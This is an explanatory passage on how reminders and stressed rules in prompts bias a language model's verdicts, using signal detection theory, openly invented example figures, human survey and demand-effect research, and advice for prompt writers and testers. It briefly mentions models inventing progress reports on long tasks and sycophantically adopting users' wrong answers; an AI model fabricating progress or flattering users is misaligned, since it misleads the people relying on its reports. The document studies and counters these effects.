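The measure d′, used earlier for safety instructions, captures a model's sensitivity. Signal detection theory pairs it with a second measure, the criterion, for the model's readiness to give one of the answers. In the sums experiment, a hit means calling a wrong sum wrong, and a false alarm means calling a correct sum wrong. If H and F are the rates of hits and false alarms, d′ is z(H) − z(F), and the criterion is:

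c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

This is the threshold for reporting a mistake. A value of zero means the model is equally likely to make either kind of error, and a negative value means it reports mistakes more readily.

Suppose the experiment produced the first two rows below. The third row shows how the results could look if only checking improved. The figures are invented.

| Condition | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Correct answers |
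|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 90% |
| Reminder | 96% | 25% | 2.43 | −0.54 | 85.5% |
| Better checking only | 96% | 4% | 3.50 | 0 | 96% |

With the reminder, the model became more likely to report mistakes but no better at telling wrong sums from correct ones. It caught 30 more of the 500 wrong sums, but also rejected 75 more of the 500 correct ones.

The reminder would do more harm in ordinary use if most sums were correct. If 100 of 1,000 sums were wrong, the reminder would lead the model to catch six more mistakes but also reject 135 more correct sums. About 30% of the mistakes it reported would be real, compared with half without the reminder.

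If we treat all the answers as independent, the standard error with 500 sums of each kind would be about 0.16 for the change in d′ and 0.08 for the change in c. The small fall in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, but the change in the criterion would be far too large for chance to explain.

Some change in the criterion is justified if people write reminders more often when a sum is wrong. For an ideal observer, under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, the change is:

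change in c = −ln(R) / d′

Here R is how many times more likely the reminder is to appear with a wrong sum than with a correct one. In the earlier invented example, the reminder raised the probability of a mistake from 0.1 to 0.2, so R is 2.25. An assistant with a d′ of 2.56 should then lower its criterion by about 0.32. A fall of 0.54 would be right only if R were about 4, so this assistant would be overreacting, as most of Laubrock's fully trained models did to the stated frequencies.

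The criterion measures how far the reminder moved the assistant towards reporting mistakes, but the comparisons are needed to explain why. Suppose the criterion fell by 0.54 when the user had typed the reminder for this sum and by only 0.10 when an app had added it. Salience and copying could hardly explain that difference if the two labels were equally long and prominent. A fall of 0.54 both times would favour the simpler explanations, but it wouldn't rule out inference, because models often keep an implied belief even after the speaker takes it back.

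## How to state rules without signalling an answer

A prompt writer can reduce a rule's unwanted influence without knowing what causes it. Deleting the reminder about mistakes works whether the assistant was inferring what the user suspects or giving the word "mistake" too much weight. Telling the assistant that the reminder is routine helps only if the assistant takes the writer's reasons into account.

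The table starts with a stressed version of the reminder and changes it step by step. In the last column, "tested" means researchers have measured the effect of a similar change, "reported" means a developer recommends the change from experience with its own models, and "reasoned" means the change follows from the arguments so far but there seems to be no published test of it. The question is "Is 17 × 6 = 102 right?" in the first four versions and "Is 17 × 6 = 102 right or wrong?" in the last two.

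| Rule | Where it appears | Inference that the change removes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "REMEMBER, you must point out EVERY mistake!" | Beside the question | Starting point | – |
| "Point out every mistake." | Beside the question | The assistant has forgotten the rule, or this sum needs special attention | Tested in people, reported for models |
| "Point out every mistake." | System prompt | The writer had this sum in mind | Reasoned |
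| "Pupils use this app to check their homework, so point out every mistake." | System prompt | The writer has some unstated worry | Reported |
| "Pupils use this app to check their homework, so say whether each sum is right or wrong." | System prompt | The writer hopes to hear about a mistake | Partly tested in models |
| No rule | – | Anything that the rule itself suggested | Reported |

Earlier results support removing the stress from a rule. Readers drew stronger inferences from redundant remarks when the remarks had exclamation marks, and Anthropic found that forceful wording could make some models overuse tools.

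### Leaving out a rule the model already follows

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* discusses a rule very similar to the reminder. It generally recommends asking Claude to verify its answer before finishing, because this reliably catches errors, especially in coding and mathematics. Claude Opus 5 is an exception because it checks its work without being asked. An instruction left over from an older prompt can make it check too much, which adds time and cost. Anthropic advises removing the instruction from prompts for this model instead of rewording it.

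Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns more generally that instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can lower output quality. It suggests removing older instructions if the model does better without them. Neither guide gives figures, and both discuss wasted effort and quality rather than wrong verdicts. The same is true of the report about the much shorter Claude Code prompt.

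Since a rule can be redundant for one model and useful for another, developers should test each model without the rule before deleting it. For the reminder, they can give the model incorrect sums and count how many it misses. A model that misses none in the test may still miss some later. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 100 trials without a miss, the model could still be missing up to about 3% of incorrect sums. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand with the same confidence would take about 3,000 trials without a miss.

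The main risk of deleting a rule is that the model may need it in rare cases. Some rules also only look redundant. Anthropic recommends telling Claude Fable 5 to check each claim about its progress against its tool results. In Anthropic's tests of long tasks, this instruction nearly eliminated invented progress reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them, though a developer might think it unnecessary for a model already trained to be honest.

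An instruction to verify can also help a model keep an answer it already got right. In *AfriSyCo*, seven open models first answered a question correctly and then received a follow-up that named a wrong option. When the follow-up presented that option only as a possibility, telling the models to verify independently lowered the rate at which they chose it from 54.1% to 26.8%. When the follow-up stated that the wrong option was correct, the same instruction lowered the rate only from 74.7% to 67.0%.

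### Stating the rule once, away from the question

A rule that has to stay should usually go in the system prompt, because the writer of that prompt can't have had a particular question, such as 17 × 6, in mind. This also puts more text between the rule and the reply, which may reduce the rule's influence. Nobody seems to have compared the same redundant rule in the system prompt and in the user's message, so for language models this advice is based on reasoning, not on a direct test.

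Survey research on people offers some support. In *Judgement in a social context*, Norbert Schwarz (1993) argues that the assumption of relevance, one proposed cause of the dilution effect, also shapes survey answers. Respondents rely on it more than usual because they can't find out what a question means; an interviewer who sticks to the script will answer only, "Whatever it means to you."

In one experiment that Schwarz describes, German students rated both their happiness and their satisfaction with life. When the two questions seemed to come from different researchers in unrelated questionnaires, the answers had a correlation of 0.96. When the same researcher introduced them together as two questions about the student's life, the correlation fell to 0.75, and average satisfaction was noticeably lower than average happiness. The students apparently assumed that one person wouldn't ask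 the same thing twice, so they looked for a difference between the questions. A rule in a system prompt similarly comes from someone other than the user, so its overlap with the user's question needs less explanation.

Repetition can also make people abandon a correct answer. In one task, a child agrees that two rows contain the same number of objects. The experimenter then spreads out one row and asks again, and many young children say the longer row has more. When the experimenter moved the objects, 13 of 80 children kept to the correct answer, compared with 50 of the same 80 when a "naughty teddy bear" disturbed the row. According to Schwarz, the children thought the experimenter's repeated question was about the length, which he had deliberately changed. After the teddy's interference, it made sense to ask about the number again.

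A long conversation is still a reason to repeat a rule, because a prompt's influence can fade as more text follows it. Anthropic suggests putting reminders in the user's turn in very long conversations. When Claude Fable 5.1 works through many rounds of tool use, Anthropic recommends resending, after each round, the instruction to run independent tool calls in parallel.

Developers who need to remind an assistant about mistakes should probably do so on a fixed schedule, such as every 20 messages, so that the timing carries no information about a particular sum. If an app sends the reminder only when a total looks suspicious, the reminder is evidence of a mistake, and an assistant that learned this pattern would be right to respond to it.

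### Giving a reason that applies to every case

Anthropic contrasts the bare rule "NEVER use ellipses" with a version that explains that software will read the reply aloud and won't be able to pronounce them. It says the explained version is more effective because Claude can generalise from the reason. For example, the model might also avoid other symbols that the software can't pronounce.

The guide to Claude Fable 5 adds that the model tends to do better when it knows the purpose of a request instead of having to infer it. This is relevant to reminders, because a reader who knows why a rule is there has less need to invent an explanation. However, Anthropic recommends giving reasons because they improve the work, and doesn't report whether they also stop a model from guessing the expected answer.

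A badly chosen reason could make the hint stronger. "Point out every mistake, because my total looks too high" reveals exactly what the user suspects. "You missed a mistake yesterday" is less specific, but an assistant might still overcorrect by finding something wrong. The reason about pupils' homework is safer because it applies equally to right and wrong sums. If the user has evidence about this sum, they should state it so that the assistant can judge how good it is.

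### Naming both outcomes

"Point out every mistake" mentions only one of the two possible results. "Say whether each sum is right or wrong" makes clear that confirming a correct sum also completes the task. It also helps if the effect comes from copying or salience, because the prompt contains the words for both verdicts.

Schwarz reports that survey respondents rarely give an opinion that isn't on the list of answers, even when the list includes "other". A prompt that allows only "right" or "wrong" could likewise lead the assistant to pick one when it lacks the information to judge. If a total depends on receipts the assistant can't see, the prompt should also let the assistant answer that it can't tell.

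A balanced question isn't automatically neutral, because naming the alternatives itself changes answers. In Parikh's study of everyday decisions, models agreed with a neutral question about one option 48% of the time, but only 31% when the prompt listed both options. When both were listed, the models more often answered "no" to each, apparently because they wouldn't rank matters of taste. This is less likely to happen with 17 × 6, which has a correct answer.

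Asking a model to consider both possibilities seems to work better than telling it to ignore what the user thinks. In *SWAY* (2026), telling models not to let the user's premise influence the answer left sycophancy unchanged or made it worse in some models, and any reductions were smallest when the user sounded most committed. A step-by-step prompt that made models consider both the user's assumption and its opposite brought sycophancy close to zero in most of them. However, on one set of questions it made Claude Haiku lean away from the user's view when the user sounded fairly or very committed. A user worried about hinting at an answer may therefore do better to ask for a verdict either way than to add "ignore what I seem to expect". The tests used assumptions that users had expressed, so they support this advice only indirectly.

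### Saying that the rule appears in every request

Some users can't edit the system prompt, or have a tool that adds text to every message. They can try to cancel the hint by writing, "I include this line in every message: say whether each sum is right or wrong."

The best evidence that this works comes from a study of people by Schwarz and colleagues. Participants read a personality sketch of a man drawn from a group that was 30% engineers and estimated the probability that he was an engineer. The average estimate was 0.76 when a psychologist had supposedly written the sketch and 0.40 when a computer had supposedly picked the same sentences at random. The lack of a human purpose may not explain the whole difference, because participants may also have thought that randomly selected sentences described the man less well.

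Two other experiments in Schwarz's review also support the conversational explanation. In one, people who heard an interviewer ask someone how she would liven up a party took the question as a sign that she was an extrovert, unless they knew that the interviewer had drawn it at random from a fishbowl. In the other, by Wright and Wells, participants judged a writer's opinions from an essay. Telling them that their materials were randomly selected made them rely less on essays whose position the experimenter had assigned. It didn't change how much they relied on essays whose writers had chosen their position, so the warning removed the false hint without making people ignore useful evidence. Schwarz (2004) concludes in *Errors of judgment and the logic of conversation* that such errors shrink or disappear when people know that the usual conversational norms don't apply.

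Models may respond less well, because even the best model that Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested often failed to drop an implied belief after the speaker took it back. The label could also draw attention to the rule, because someone who reads "This is routine, and I'm not suggesting that anything is wrong" may wonder why the user wrote it.

Anthropic describes a similar choice between removing a cue and adding text to counteract it. In very long sessions, Claude Fable 5 sometimes tries to wrap up its work early, most often when the software shows it a countdown of how much more text it can process. Anthropic recommends hiding the countdown where possible. If the software has to show it, a sentence assuring the model that it has plenty of room helps. Likewise, labelling a rule as routine is best kept for rules that the user can't delete or move.

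### When the prompt is a test

People who test models have a further reason to avoid hints, because a hint can produce the result they are looking for. Psychologists have studied the same problem in their own experiments. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, gave the name "demand characteristics" to all the cues that convey an experiment's hypothesis to participants. He argued that participants want the study to succeed, so they tend to behave in ways that support the hypothesis, often without realising it.

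Orne also found that participants would see a purpose in almost any task. In informal trials with groups of three or four, he asked people to add up rows of random digits, then tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start another. They kept going for hours, and when asked afterwards, they described the task as an endurance test or something similar. If models have learned to read instructions the same way, a tester can't assume that a pointless rule will have no effect.

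But expectations don't always change behaviour. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a study by Mummolo and Peterson with over 12,000 participants, in which stating the hypothesis did not alter the measured effects. Orne suspected that subtle cues were the most powerful, because people who are fully aware of what the experimenter wants may act against it in an effort to be honest.

Language models can show something that looks like a demand effect. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tried to reproduce classic psychology findings in models, and some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. The models may have been giving the result they thought the researcher expected. But the name could also have led them to repeat the published result from their training data, without guessing anything about who was asking.

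### A check with three versions of the prompt

Orne's own solution was to keep the task the same and change only the cues. In one study, everyone spent four hours in a comfortable, well-lit room with iced water and a sandwich. One group had a red "panic button" and believed the study was about sensory deprivation, while the other had no button and believed they were the control group. The groups differed in the direction the cues suggested on 13 of 14 measures, but only six of these differences were statistically significant, even by a lenient standard.

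Testers can do the same with a rule. They give the model the same items without the rule, with a plain version of it and with a stressed version, and make half of the correct answers "right" and half "wrong". Each question should start a new conversation. With 500 correct sums and 500 incorrect ones, the results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Prompt | Correct sums called wrong | Incorrect sums called wrong | All answers correct |
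|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4% | 92% | 94% |
| "Point out every mistake." | 5% | 93% | 94% |
| "You MUST point out EVERY mistake!" | 11% | 95% | 92% |

Here the plain rule makes almost no difference, so the tester could probably leave it out. With the stressed rule, the model finds 15 more of the 500 mistakes but also rejects 35 more of the 500 correct sums.

Testers should report the shift for correct and incorrect sums separately, along with the criterion from signal detection theory if they want a single measure of the model's readiness to report mistakes. Since all three versions use the same sums, they can calculate the uncertainty from the verdicts that changed. Suppose that the stressed rule changed 40 verdicts on correct sums from "right" to "wrong" and 5 from "wrong" to "right". With *b* = 40, *c* = 5 and *n* = 500:

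shift = (*b* − *c*) / *n* = 7 percentage points

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* ≈ 1.3 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.4 to 9.6 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the shift.

Parikh recommends comparing cues within the same sentence because the wording of the comparison prompt can change the result. For a stressed rule, this means that the plain and stressed versions should differ only in the capitals, the exclamation mark or the word "must". Testers should also try several wordings. In *AfriSyCo*, a paraphrase in Twi lowered the rate at which the model Qwen3 chose the wrong option from 70.8% to 4.2%. Parikh's test, which limited replies to yes or no, cost only about a dollar per model.

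Testers who want opposing cues, like the reversed reminder suggested earlier, can follow *SyPS* (2026), which puts the same items into eight versions of a prompt. In one version the user asks for reassurance that they are right, in another the user mentions that some people think they may be wrong, and in a third the user asks for an independent judgement.

Before running any tests, testers can use Orne's "pre-experimental inquiry". He showed people the materials and explained the procedure, but didn't let them do the task, and then asked what they thought he was trying to prove. A tester can show the prompt to a few colleagues who don't know the correct answers and ask which verdict its writer seems to want. If most of them say "wrong" for a mixture of right and wrong sums, the wording is hinting at that answer. Asking a language model is quicker, but its reply shows only what the prompt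 could suggest.
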